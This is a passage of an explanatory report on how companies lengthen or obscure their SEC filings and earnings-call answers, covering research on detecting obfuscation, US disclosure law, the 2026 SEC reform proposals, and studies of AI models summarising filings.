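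Another test used records of who had downloaded reports from the SEC's website. Where more readers had downloaded both the current report and the previous one, share prices reacted sooner and subsequent returns were less predictable. The difference in subsequent returns was statistically significant for only two of the four similarity measures, and companies with careful readers may also differ in other ways. Still, both tests support inattention as the explanation.

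These results can be consistent with Li's finding that readability and length did not predict returns, because the two studies measured different things. Investors may know that a company with a 200-page report is complicated and still miss a new warning on page 83. When Cohen and colleagues controlled for each report's length and changes in its length, changes in wording still predicted returns. Increases in length also predicted lower returns. This is closer to evidence about verbosity itself, although a company with new problems has more to write about.

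None of this shows that managers wanted investors to miss the changes. Baxter published its warning, and much of the text around it was carried over from earlier years. Lawyers may add a warning only to protect the company in court. But a manager who would prefer that investors overlook a problem can rely on the old text to hide it, and a test of whether companies write more when they have something to hide would not detect this.

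### Results since 2014

Once the study was public, investors could have copied the strategy and competed away its profits. Nguyen and Shim (2026) tested whether this had happened in *Reading Between the Lines*. They work for Research Affiliates, an investment firm with a commercial interest in such strategies. Que Nguyen is a different person from Quoc Nguyen of the original study. They sorted the 1,000 largest US stocks into three groups by Jaccard similarity for each quarter from April 1995 to September 2025.

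| Period | Most changed reports | Least changed reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2025 | −1.5% a year | +1.4% a year | 2.9 points |
| 2015–2025 | −2.4% a year | +1.7% a year | 4.1 points |

The returns are relative to all 1,000 stocks. The gap was wider in the years after the original data ended, and it kept growing for twelve months after a filing. Nguyen and Shim warned that the last decade had been unusually good for large, established companies, which tend to keep their wording stable. Their sample also overlaps with the original one for twenty years, so only the later period tests the result on new data.

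Besides inattention, they suggested that companies publicise good news but slip bad news into revised filings. They also thought investors might want compensation for the uncertainty that a rewritten report signals. That last explanation doesn't seem to fit the results, because such compensation should raise the later returns of companies that rewrote their reports, and those returns were lower.

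In the example the researchers chose, Citigroup's similarity score fell from 0.72 for its 2006 report to 0.50 for its 2007 report, which it filed as the subprime mortgage crisis was spreading. The bank had dropped a risk measure it had featured prominently, merged several business segments into broader ones and added a section on its exposure to real estate. The scores of four other large US banks rose slightly. Some of Citigroup's changes gave readers more information and others gave less, but a similarity score doesn't distinguish between them, so someone still has to read the passages that changed.

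Companies could make an important change harder to find by rewording harmless passages every year. But this would also move them into the group with the most changed reports, whose shares an investor using this strategy sells. The number of changes in the average annual report rose more than twelvefold over the years that Cohen and colleagues studied, though they did not attribute the increase to companies trying to hide important changes.

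A dishonest company can escape the comparison more simply by keeping last year's wording. Nguyen and Shim found that the reports of Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed after accounting frauds, gave little warning of this kind. The reports of Silicon Valley Bank also gave little warning, as the bank failed in a run that developed too quickly to show up between one report and the next.

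## Earnings calls and the attempt to separate concealment from complicated news

A manager can get a high Fog score by hiding something in convoluted sentences or by explaining something difficult in detail. Technical language may be the quickest way to inform an expert. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise language helps specialists exchange information on earnings calls, where time is short.

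Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, pointed out that a raw complexity score mixes informative detail, which reduces information asymmetry (the gap between what some parties to a trade know and what others know), with obfuscation, which increases it. Readers can't tell from the raw score what the manager intended, or even whether investors ended up better informed. To separate the two components, the researchers needed a measure of how complicated the subject was that did not come from the manager, so they took one from the language of outside analysts.

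### How the method works

Public companies commonly hold an earnings call every quarter. Managers give a prepared presentation of the results, then answer questions from analysts, who forecast the company's profits for brokers and investors. The researchers assumed that analysts, who are discussing the same business, have little reason to make it sound more complicated than it is. If the analysts' questions are also full of long words and long sentences, the subject probably requires them.

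The method starts with three Fog scores for each call: one for the presentation, one for the managers' answers and one for the analysts' questions. A regression then finds the formula that best predicts the managers' scores across all the calls:

Managers' Fog = constant + b × analysts' Fog + effects of business characteristics + remainder

In *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity on Conference Calls?*, Bushee and Huang later applied the same formula with twelve business characteristics, including company size, debt, research spending and acquisitions. They estimated it separately for presentations and answers. The predicted score is the "information component", and the remainder is the "obfuscation component".

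Nobody can observe intent, so Bushee, Gow and Taylor tested whether the two components had the expected effects on information asymmetry. They used 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, according to Thomas Arnold's digest of the study for the CFA Institute (2018). They inferred asymmetry from illiquidity, or how far a share price moves for each dollar traded. If some traders know much more than others, the less informed are wary of trading with them, so even a modest order can move the price.

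Overall complexity was associated with more information asymmetry. When complexity was split into two components, the information component was associated with less asymmetry and the obfuscation component with more. At median values, the obfuscation component reduced liquidity by as much as 12 percent. With a reduction of that size, $10 million of trading that would otherwise move a share price by 1 percent would move it by a little over 1.1 percent. Arnold also notes that complex language at poorly performing companies was generally a mixture of obfuscation and information, so investors cannot tell from bad results alone which one they are hearing.

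### Two managers with the same score

Suppose two managers' answers both have a Fog score of 15. One manager runs a gene therapy company, and her analysts score 16. The other runs a chain of car washes, and his analysts score 10. Suppose also that the companies' other characteristics affect the prediction equally, and that the regression predicts a manager's score as 7 + 0.5 × the analysts' score.

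| Company | Analysts' Fog | Manager's expected Fog | Manager's actual Fog | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | 16 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Car washes | 10 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

The two managers would look alike on a raw score. The gene therapy manager scores exactly as expected from her analysts' questions, while the car wash manager scores three points higher than expected. That is a large gap, twice the standard deviation of the remainder for answers in Bushee and Huang's data (1.5).

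### What the remainder predicts

The liquidity test links a large remainder to a wider information gap between investors, but it doesn't show that managers intended that gap, because unintentional rambling would also leave some listeners less informed than others. A remainder that grows when managers have more to hide would be better evidence of intent.

Bushee and Huang looked for this in later data. They estimated the formula on 71,648 calls from 2006 to 2016 and had enough information to run their main tests on almost 30,000 of them. A larger obfuscation component predicted lower growth in operating profit the next year, while a larger information component predicted higher growth. The version published in 2024 reports the same pattern.

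The effect is small. For a company with $1 billion in assets, a presentation one standard deviation foggier than expected was associated with about $1.2 million less growth in annual operating profit, compared with average growth of about $5 million. But the link was roughly three times as strong at companies whose quarterly earnings per share had risen by no more than three cents from a year earlier. Such companies are more likely to have managed their earnings to avoid a fall, and so to have something to conceal.

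Analysts lowered their forecasts after calls with a large obfuscation component, and share prices fell immediately. But when managers' answers were less clear than expected, analysts' forecasts also became less accurate and differed more from one another. Analysts seem to have recognised evasion as bad news without learning how bad the news was, so obfuscation can hamper overseers even when they notice it.

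Share prices did not react during the call to the information component of managers' complex language. They rose only after analysts had published their reports. This suggests that investors who could not ask questions themselves found it harder to recognise useful complexity than evasion.

### Whether analysts are a fair benchmark

Analysts ask their questions after the presentation, so they may pick up the manager's language. Suppose the car wash manager talks at length about "throughput optimisation", and his analysts adopt enough of his jargon to raise their score from 10 to 14. His expected score rises from 12 to 14, and his remainder falls from 3 to 1, even though he is hiding as much as before.

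People on these calls adapt to each other. Rennekamp, Sethuraman and Steenhoven (2022), in *Engagement in earnings conference calls*, studied how closely managers and analysts match each other's style. In one experiment, MBA students played managers and answered a recorded question from an analyst. They matched the analyst's style more closely when they had more reason to engage, such as the analyst's experience and achievements. Rennekamp and colleagues measured small function words such as articles and prepositions, which speakers choose without thinking, so the experiment doesn't show how far Fog scores converge. It also had managers adapting to the analyst, whereas obfuscation would be concealed if analysts copied managers.

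Bushee and Huang rely on some influence of this kind. They assume that managers who want to inform will engage with analysts and encourage complex questions, while managers who want to say little will not. This could explain why the information component predicts good results, but it means the benchmark partly reflects the manager's choices as well as how complicated the business is.

Analysts also have reasons to withhold what they know. Haag, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *Analysts' Strategic Information Revelation in Conference Calls*, found that analysts reveal less new information in their questions when they are better informed or when competition is strong. If they protect what they know by asking simple questions about a difficult subject, the benchmark will be too low and a candid manager will appear to be obfuscating.

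Managers can influence who provides the benchmark. In *Playing Favorites*, later published as *Casting Conference Calls*, Cohen, Lou and Malloy found that companies that called disproportionately on bullish analysts tended to do worse afterwards. A friendly analyst's language may be no more complicated than a hostile one's, but she is less likely to ask the question that exposes the problem.

### What else is in the remainder

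In Bushee and Huang's data, analysts' language and the business characteristics together explained only 7 percent of the variation in the complexity of presentations and 21 percent of the variation in the complexity of answers. The obfuscation component contains all the rest, including complexity that comes from clumsy speech, an executive's imperfect English or a transcriber's use of commas where someone else would put full stops.

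The numbers a manager quotes may also cause errors. Siano and Wysocki found that numbers account for much of the link between readability and company results, but the twelve characteristics do not include how many a manager quotes.

Bushee and Huang reduced the problem by comparing each company with itself over time. If a chief executive always speaks in long sentences, that habit cannot explain why one of her calls precedes a worse year than another. The comparison does not remove errors that vary from call to call, such as those caused by a new finance director who speaks poorly.

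Lee, an accounting researcher, faced a similar difficulty when studying managers who give scripted answers. He told Thomson Reuters (2016) that an executive who is not fluent may simply prefer to prepare answers in advance, so listeners need to know how that person usually speaks. He recommended listening for shifts between spontaneous and scripted answers within a call, which may signal a sensitive subject.

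The method also can't measure total obfuscation. A regression sets the average remainder to zero, so if every manager added two points of needless complexity, the constant would absorb them and no one's score would change. *Unraveling Managerial Tangents in Firm Disclosure* (2023) notes that managers can learn to use simpler language, which would lower their scores, and proposes checking whether their answers stay on the topic of the question. A short, plain answer would pass the Fog test even if it answered a different question.

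### Complex reports after very good news

In Aghamolla and Smith's model, a manager can issue a simple report, a complex report that contains more information, or a complex report padded with irrelevant detail. All investors can see whether a report is complex, but only sophisticated investors can tell the two kinds of complex report apart. In the model, complex reports follow both very good and very bad news.

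In Aghamolla and Smith's model, a manager with excellent news gives the full technical account because she wants the strongest possible reaction from investors, while one with terrible news pads her report to get the weakest. A manager with moderately bad news would also like a weak reaction, but she writes simply because, if she padded her report, sophisticated investors would value her company like those with terrible news. Aghamolla and Smith assume that some managers can't choose how complex their reports are, which keeps padding from unravelling as it should have in the number game.

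Bertomeu objects that investors respond badly to complexity, but this objection applies to only one of the model's two possible outcomes. In the other outcome, simple reports can convey almost as much as complex ones, so managers with moderately good news write simply too. Complex reports then come disproportionately from managers with bad news, and share prices fall on average when these reports appear.

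Aghamolla and Smith looked for the predicted pattern in quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019. They sorted the reports into ten groups by how the share price had reacted to the company's earnings announcement. Reports were most complex after the best and worst reactions, on the Fog index and three other measures. The pattern was stronger at companies with more institutional investors, as expected if those investors are the readers who can follow technical detail. But the differences were tiny, with the ten groups' average Fog scores spanning only about 0.15 points.

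Even a small U-shape can mislead a researcher who fits a straight line to the data. If reports score 19.65 for complexity after both very good and very bad news and 19.5 in between, the line may be flat, and complexity will seem unrelated to performance. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* therefore recommends examining very good and very bad news separately.

### Readers who turn to other sources

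An experiment by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp found that readers of hard text rely more on outside sources. According to the magazine CFO, 203 people acted as prospective investors in an imaginary sporting-goods company. They read a press release reporting that earnings had missed the company's own forecast, but that sales were up 6.6 percent on the year before and net income was up 5.8 percent. Half the participants received a version with subheadings and short, active sentences, and the other half received a harder-to-read version with the same data. Participants could also open three outside opinions, either all favourable or all unfavourable, before rating the company's value from 1 to 11.

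| Press release | Favourable outside opinions | Unfavourable outside opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 6.90 | 6.80 |
| Hard to read | 6.91 | 6.10 |

The outside opinions made a 0.10-point difference when the release was easy to read and a 0.81-point difference when it was hard to read. Readers of the hard version also felt less comfortable judging the company from the release. A hard-to-read release therefore backfired mainly when the outsiders were critical. A company with favourable outside opinions lost nothing by making its release hard to read, which gives managers another reason to call on friendly analysts.

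Seventy-five participants opened none of the outside opinions, and they too rated the company lower when the release was hard to read. This seems to conflict with an earlier result. *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability* (Rennekamp, 2012) found that small investors react less strongly to text that is hard to read, whether the news is good or bad. If so, a manager could soften bad news by making it hard to read. The results may be compatible, though, because the sporting-goods release contained good figures as well as bad, and readers who were less impressed by the good ones would give a lower rating.

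The table also shows that readers of the easy version hardly responded to unfavourable opinions. Asay and his colleagues thought that readable reports might lead investors to rely too much on the company. Asay told CFO that most unreadable reports are probably not written that way on purpose, because clear writing is hard.

### What anyone copying the method would need

To use the method elsewhere, an overseer needs a benchmark from an independent party who speaks on the same subject. That party should have no stake in making the subject look simple or complicated, and the writer should not be able to choose or influence them. The overseer also needs many comparable cases, because one pair of texts isn't enough to tell how closely writers normally follow the benchmark.

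Two full accounts of the same work, such as two surveyors' reports on one building, would be a better benchmark for length than analysts' questions, which are naturally shorter than answers. For an AI agent, a developer could have a second system examine the same work and write its own report before seeing the agent's. But if the developer had trained both systems with a model judge that has a length bias, a preference for longer answers even when their content is no better, both reports might be padded. The comparison would then make the padding look like a normal response to a complicated task.

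## What US securities rules do about long and unclear filings

US courts and the SEC can require a company to include certain facts in its filings, put them where shareholders will look and write them plainly. They can do this without knowing whether managers made a filing long on purpose. These requirements are decades old, and filings have grown much longer since, largely because of other disclosure rules.

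### What a company has to include

US law forbids a company to leave out a material fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. How much a company must write therefore depends on how important a fact must be to count as material. The Supreme Court set that threshold in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before a vote.

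National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC Industries, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. In 1969 the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of the business to National in exchange for National preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank thought the terms fair, partly because they offered a "substantial premium" over the market price of TSC's shares. It omitted the bank's view that the warrants were worth about $3.50 each, though they were trading at $5.25. Holders of TSC common stock would get a premium of 22 percent if the warrants were valued at their market price, but the Court of Appeals calculated that the premium would be 2 percent at the bank's value.

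The Court of Appeals ruled without a trial for Northway, the shareholder who sued. It counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. It also held that the omissions in this case were not so obviously important that a judge could rule on them without a trial.

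Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that a low threshold could lead managers afraid of lawsuits to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The SEC had asked the Court to uphold the earlier ruling, but its chairman now quotes Marshall's warning.

The Court's higher threshold does less to shorten filings than one might expect, because adding text costs little and the Court attached no penalty to disclosing too much. Suppose omitting a material fact would cost a company $10 million in damages, and adding a paragraph costs $1,000. The company then saves money, on average, by including any fact with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found material. If the change from "might" to "would" cuts that chance for some trivial fact from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the company should still include it, because 0.1 percent is ten times the break-even level.

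### True statements in the wrong place

Under the buried facts doctrine, courts can find a disclosure inadequate because of where it appears, even if every word is true. A company that puts a fact in a footnote on the last page may therefore not have adequately disclosed it. Greco (2017), in *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings*, described how courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, have used this rarely invoked doctrine.

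A Delaware judge applied it in *Vento v. Curry* (2017). A company asked its shareholders to approve issuing stock to pay for a merger, and an affiliate of its financial adviser stood to earn fees for financing the deal. The proxy statement didn't disclose those fees, but the defendants argued that shareholders could work them out. One table listed $14.025 million of "financing commitment fees". The company had identified the affiliate as the source of 40 percent of the debt roughly 100 pages into a separate filing, made a few months earlier. A shareholder who found both figures could multiply them to get about $5.6 million.

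The judge blocked the vote and wrote that one would expect such facts "in plain English in one place". A shareholder with time to read 60 pages would have had little chance of finding both figures, especially since the second was in a document she had no particular reason to open.

The D.C. Circuit declined to apply the doctrine in *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986). Financial General was a bank holding company merging with a company owned by a group of investors. Two of its directors, Clark Clifford and Robert Altman, also worked for those investors. The main text of the proxy statement reported that both men were directors of the investors' companies and that their law firm had represented the investors in the takeover. Only the annexes revealed that Clifford was also chairman of the acquiring company and Altman its president.

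The judges agreed that Clifford and Altman's dual roles were probably important to shareholders. But they held that a fact counts as buried only if there is some conceivable danger that a reasonable shareholder would fail to connect the scattered facts and grasp their overall meaning. They saw no such danger here, because a shareholder would know that the two men had very close ties to the buyers even without reading the annexes.

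In *TCG Securities v. Southern Union* (1990), a Delaware court rejected the idea of a flat ban on putting material facts in footnotes, reasoning that whether a fact is buried is "not logically susceptible to a bright line test". The footnote in that case described pending lawsuits, which the company also covered in the annual report attached to the proxy statement. The court contrasted it with a 1970s prospectus that described a company's voting rules in its summary and main text, then disclosed in a footnote near the end that those rules were no longer valid. Such a ban would treat the two footnotes alike, although only the second contradicted what most readers would have read.

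Because of this flexibility, companies can't be sure what is acceptable. Two weeks before *Vento*, in another Delaware case, the court accepted a disclosure in a 319-page form that Goldman Sachs, which was advising the target of a merger, owned shares in the buyer. Greco thought the two decisions were compatible because Goldman owned more of its client than of the buyer and so had no material conflict to disclose.

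The doctrine also depends on someone finding the buried fact. A shareholder can't sue over it until she or her lawyer does, so the best-hidden facts are the least likely to reach a court.

### The plain English rule

The SEC has worried about long filings since at least 1969, when the Wheat Report it commissioned recommended avoiding long, complex or verbose writing. In 1997 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, warned that too much information can be as much of a problem as too little, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016). In *Plain English Disclosure* (1998), the SEC conceded that its years of advice on clear writing had not brought widespread improvement, and it replaced the advice with a binding rule.

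The rule applies to prospectuses, the documents in which companies offer securities for sale. It covers the front and back cover pages, the summary and the section on risk factors. In these parts companies must substantially follow six principles:

- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday language
- active voice
- complicated material set out in tables or bulleted lists where this can be done
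- no lawyers' jargon, and no business terms that only specialists know
- no multiple negatives

For example, a company could once have written "No assurance can be given that the Company will not be unable to meet its obligations under the Notes." Under the rule, it would have to write something like "We may be unable to repay the notes", which is less than half as long and much harder to misread.

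A looser standard applies to the rest of the prospectus, which must be clear, concise and understandable. Companies should avoid vague boilerplate and repetition that makes the document longer without improving it.

The SEC had considered limiting the length of the summary and the number of risk factors, and making companies rank their risks by importance. It dropped these ideas after public comment, though it limited the front cover to one page. A company could therefore comply by replacing one unclear warning with 11 clear ones. In 2020 the SEC required companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of them of no more than two pages, but the company chooses what goes into it.

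The agency expected plain English to shorten documents anyway. It reported that companies in a pilot programme had cut theirs by 11 percent on average, which would take 13 pages off a typical 116-page prospectus. More than 75 companies had volunteered for the programme, but the average comes from only six. One of them cut its document by 35 percent, after spending 75 percent more time on it than usual. Without that company, the average falls to about 6 percent. One of the other five estimated that its document had become slightly longer. The pilot suggests that companies can shorten a filing considerably if they put in the work, but it doesn't suggest that most companies will do so.

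### Did filings become clearer?

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, examined prospectuses and 10-Ks from 1994 to 2009 and concluded that the SEC's 1998 plain English rule had a substantive effect on how managers write. The rule did not cover 10-Ks, but the SEC encouraged plain English in all filings, and companies became more likely to improve the style of their 10-Ks before issuing new shares. Companies with better corporate governance were more likely to comply.

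Anand, Basu and Pathak (2021), in *A new proxy of financial texts' readability*, also found an improvement, but only on their own measure. Their "semantic complexity index" compares a text's tone based on a count of positive and negative words with its tone when phrases and modifiers are taken into account. For example, the word "losses" is negative, but "barely any losses" is good news. The more a text relies on such phrases and modifiers, the higher it tends to score.

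This index fell steadily after 1999 for a large majority of US companies, but the Fog index, word count, file size and several other measures showed no such improvement. Both findings can hold because a company can write more directly while covering more topics. Deleting "slightly" and "however" makes a text more direct but hardly changes its length or its share of long words.

A filing with a lower semantic complexity score may not be clearer. "Sales fell slightly" scores as more complex than "sales fell", but it tells investors more. The index does have some support, since share prices were more volatile after companies filed higher-scoring reports, as one would expect if investors found those reports harder to interpret.

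Anand and colleagues attribute the decline to the plain English rule, partly because the companies with the most complex language improved the most. But companies with unusually high scores in one year tend to have lower scores later even if no rule changes. The SEC also introduced the rule for everyone at once, so there was no comparable group of US companies without the rule to compare them with.

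The measures that did not improve may matter more to a reader with limited time. Clear sentences make each page easier to understand, but if the number of pages doubles, she may still miss the one she needs.

### How SEC staff find unclear filings

Before a company can sell securities to the public, its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, has to take effect. SEC staff may review it and send a comment letter asking for changes. Companies often ask the agency to speed up the effective date, and when the plain English rule was new, the law firm Simpson Thacher told clients that the staff would consider compliance when deciding on these requests. Unclear writing could therefore delay a company's fundraising. This may be one reason companies made their 10-Ks clearer before selling shares, though they also needed to attract investors.

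SEC staff have less leverage over a 10-K, because companies can send it to investors without the staff's approval. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, so an unclear report may circulate for a long time before the agency objects. Comment letters can also make filings longer. Most preparers in the survey Bloomfield cited rarely or never remove a disclosure they added after a staff comment.

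Software could help SEC staff choose which reports to read. Loughran and McDonald say the SEC once considered using the Fog index to identify badly written documents. Because the index counts ordinary business words as difficult, it would often have led the staff to the wrong reports. Comparing each report with the previous year's would probably be more useful, since it would show the staff which passages had changed.

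The SEC doesn't publish the criteria its staff use to select filings for review. This makes it harder for companies to write around the criteria, but it also means outsiders can't judge how well the selection works. As a result, the public has much more information about how companies should write than about how well the staff catch faults in filings. Published comment letters show the faults the staff raised, but not the ones they missed.

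### Why filings kept growing

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) studied almost 76,000 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Over that period the median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. At 250 words a minute, the extra text would take an investor about an hour and 50 minutes to read. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific, and companies reused more of their text from one year to the next.

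Li found that reports by companies with losses were about 20 percent longer. The median report was growing by about 5 percent a year, so four years of growth would add about as much text.

NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018) reports a much larger increase, with 10-Ks more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995. The slightly different dates can't explain the gap, so the two figures are presumably based on different definitions of what the report includes. The lower figure comes from a study designed to measure trends in the text itself.

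Dyer and colleagues looked for the source of the growth using a program that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics in the reports, three accounted for virtually all the growth: internal controls, risk factors, and fair value and impairment, which covers estimates of what assets are worth and write-downs when they lose value.

Disclosures about fair value, internal controls and risk factors all grew sharply in the years when new requirements took effect. These were a new accounting standard for fair value, Sarbanes-Oxley for internal controls, and an SEC rule for risk factors in annual reports. Lawsuits, globalisation and more complicated businesses explained little of the trend. In a published comment, *Discussion of the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Miller (2017) advised readers to be cautious about the study because its approach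 is so high-level.

The rules prompted the growth, but companies still decided how much to write. Many added text on these topics even when the requirement was barely relevant to them, and the additions were especially repetitive and generic. Companies tailored their fair value disclosures more, and there they seem to have felt freer to leave out immaterial information. Much of the added length therefore seems to come from caution rather than concealment, though longer reports also help managers who have something to hide.

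In 1998 the SEC required companies to write the risk factors in their prospectuses in plain English, but it didn't limit how many they could list. It extended the plain English rules to annual and other regular reports in 2005. According to IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016), that change was mentioned in two sentences of a 341-page SEC document.

### The 2026 proposals

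On 13 January 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, opened a review of Regulation S-K, which lists most of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. He said investors faced an "avalanche of immaterial information", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Seeks Ideas to Cut 'Immaterial' Corporate Reporting* (2026). He asked for suggestions by 13 April, and the agency received more than 100 letters.

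Several law firms suggested a "materiality overlay", which would let a company skip any item in Regulation S-K that was not material to it. Some of the firms would not apply it to executive pay. In July, Atkins said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that the overlay "may be helpful", but he did not present it as a formal SEC proposal. He also argued that information is material only if it helps investors evaluate financial returns. The 1976 test is less explicit, since it refers to whatever a reasonable shareholder would consider important in deciding how to vote.

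An overlay would shorten filings only if companies used it. Atkins acknowledged that companies are reluctant to delete old disclosures, and that some include an item simply because a competitor has. Companies would also still have the incentives in the $10 million example, since they can safely include a trivial fact but may have to defend in court a decision to leave it out.

The SEC has gone further on executive pay, with a formal proposal on 13 November. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive revision of these rules since 2006. The main changes appear in a press release by the SEC (2026):

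| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Executives covered | Usually five or more | Usually two |
| Total perks per executive that trigger disclosure | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Main pay tables | Four | Three |
| Topics listed for the written discussion of pay | 15 examples | Three required |

The full text of the SEC's proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), runs to more than 200 pages, though the agency posted a summary of at most 100 words with it. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. If the SEC adopts it in 2027, companies that report on a calendar year could start using the new rules in their 2028 proxy statements and would have to use them from 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

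### When shorter means less informative

The proposed perks threshold could deprive investors of useful information. Suppose a chief executive takes $90,000 worth of private trips on the company jet and has no other perks. Her company must report them now but would not have to under the proposal. The sum is trivial for a large company, but some shareholders may want to know whether the board keeps her spending under control. Companies would also have more freedom in valuing perks, and could use the values they calculate for tax purposes. If trips that cost the company $200,000 had a tax value of $60,000, they too could fall below the threshold.

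Whether cuts help a reader depends on what companies remove. A reviewer who can read only 60 pages of a 600-page report has a one in ten chance of finding a vital page. If the company cuts the report to 60 pages, she will find the page as long as it is still there. The cut therefore helps her if the page has more than a one in ten chance of surviving it. But when many shareholders read the full report, one of them may find the page and tell the others, whereas none of them can find a page that the company has removed. This argument against cuts is stronger if software does the reading.

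An overlay would also make omissions harder to interpret. If a company skips an item, investors may not know whether it had nothing to report or judged the matter immaterial. The SEC could reduce this problem by requiring companies to list the items they left out as immaterial, which would add about a line per item.

The risk factors section is hard to cut well. It was one of the three main sources of growth in filing length, and much of it is boilerplate, but it is also the section where Cohen and colleagues found that changes best predicted share returns. Removing stale warnings would make new ones easier to spot, but if companies had more discretion over the whole section, they might leave out some of the new warnings too.

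The public has objected most strongly to a separate SEC plan to let companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. The accounting professor Tzachi Zach counted more than 170,000 original comment letters by 8 August 2026, of which 99.5 percent opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The campaign Keep It Quarterly later put the total above 200,000 in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), and complained that Atkins attributed the letters to a misunderstanding of the plan.

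The campaign invites visitors to send a comment in two minutes, so the letters are not a representative survey of investors. But some specialists share the letter writers' doubts. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), a group of professors argued that the SEC had overstated the plan's benefits and understated its harms. The plan was still a proposal when they published this on 24 November.

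The letters are weaker evidence about length, because the plan concerns how often companies report, and a half-yearly report could be as long as a quarterly one. But the plan would cut regular reports from four a year to two. Investors who look for changes in wording would have half as many chances to find them, and a company could wait longer before putting a new problem in writing.

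## Company filings read by machines

When Atkins testified to a House committee in February 2026, he brought the 1,000-page 10-K of Entergy, an electricity company, to show how burdensome disclosure had become. Congressman Bill Foster replied that machines can analyse such a document in minutes. Sandy Peters, who heads financial reporting policy at the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, described the exchange in a guest post for CFO and agreed with Foster.

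Peters, who was giving her own opinions, called page counts "largely irrelevant". She argued that investors get their figures from data providers and increasingly use AI tools to read the text. These tools can pick out a small change in a company's risk factors, and the investor can then ask what prompted it. Investors who use them spend almost no effort on old warnings.

A program can read all 600 pages of a report when a human reviewer has time for only 60. But Peters gave no figures on how many investors use such tools or how well the tools work, and share prices suggest that many investors still miss changes in the reports. Nguyen and Shim found a gap in returns between companies with stable reports and companies with heavily revised ones. If machine reading had brought every change to investors' attention, that gap should have shrunk, but it widened after 2014.

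One possible reason is that a person still has to use what the program finds. An investor who gives a language model 600 pages usually gets back a page or two, so she depends on what the model keeps.

### Bloat

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, tried to use that choice to measure padding. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise MD&As and earnings calls without a length limit, and then calculated how much of each text had disappeared:

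Bloat = (length of original − length of summary) / length of original

An MD&A of 20,000 words that the model shortens to 5,000 has a bloat of 0.75. Unlike the Fog index, bloat is meant to detect repetition and irrelevance even when the words are short. The researchers illustrated it with Disney's earnings call of November 2022, in which the chief executive, Bob Chapek, said little about poor results but talked a good deal about Halloween at Disneyland. The model reduced almost two paragraphs about Halloween and similar celebrations to one short sentence, and the call had the highest bloat of any Disney call since 2015.

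None of the results in the paper by Kim and colleagues can be relied on. An author withdrew it in October 2025 because a co-author's independent replication did not support the findings. In the January 2024 draft, the researchers had warned that they were re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions. *Bloated Disclosures* had reported more bloat at companies with losses, and that where disclosures were bloated, share prices reflected information less efficiently and information asymmetry was higher. No published version appears to have replaced the withdrawn paper. In June 2026 a University of Chicago page still showed the abstract without mentioning the withdrawal.

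The measure is interesting, but it treats everything the model drops as padding. Suppose an MD&A reports record profits and adds that half of them came from selling a warehouse. If the summary omits the sale, the measure counts that disclosure as bloat. The result also depends on which model writes the summary. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 could not meaningfully summarise financial reports, although those reports were full of tables and so may have been harder to summarise than an MD&A.

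### What summaries leave out

Models have improved a lot since then, but their summaries still leave out important details. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a summary leads to a different investment decision from the full text. The study used 300 MD&As from quarterly reports and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from 2025 and from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each text into a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 percent of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full text and once from the summary.

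| What the models read the second time | Decision changed, MD&As | Decision changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |

Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some decisions changed even when the models reread the same text. Ordinary summaries changed more than four times as many decisions as rereading did. Summaries could change decisions without containing anything false because they mainly left out context, meaning the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts that help a reader judge how much weight to give a headline figure. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the MD&As but 9 percent of those in the summaries, which implies that a piece of context was about 30 percent as likely to be kept as any other fact.

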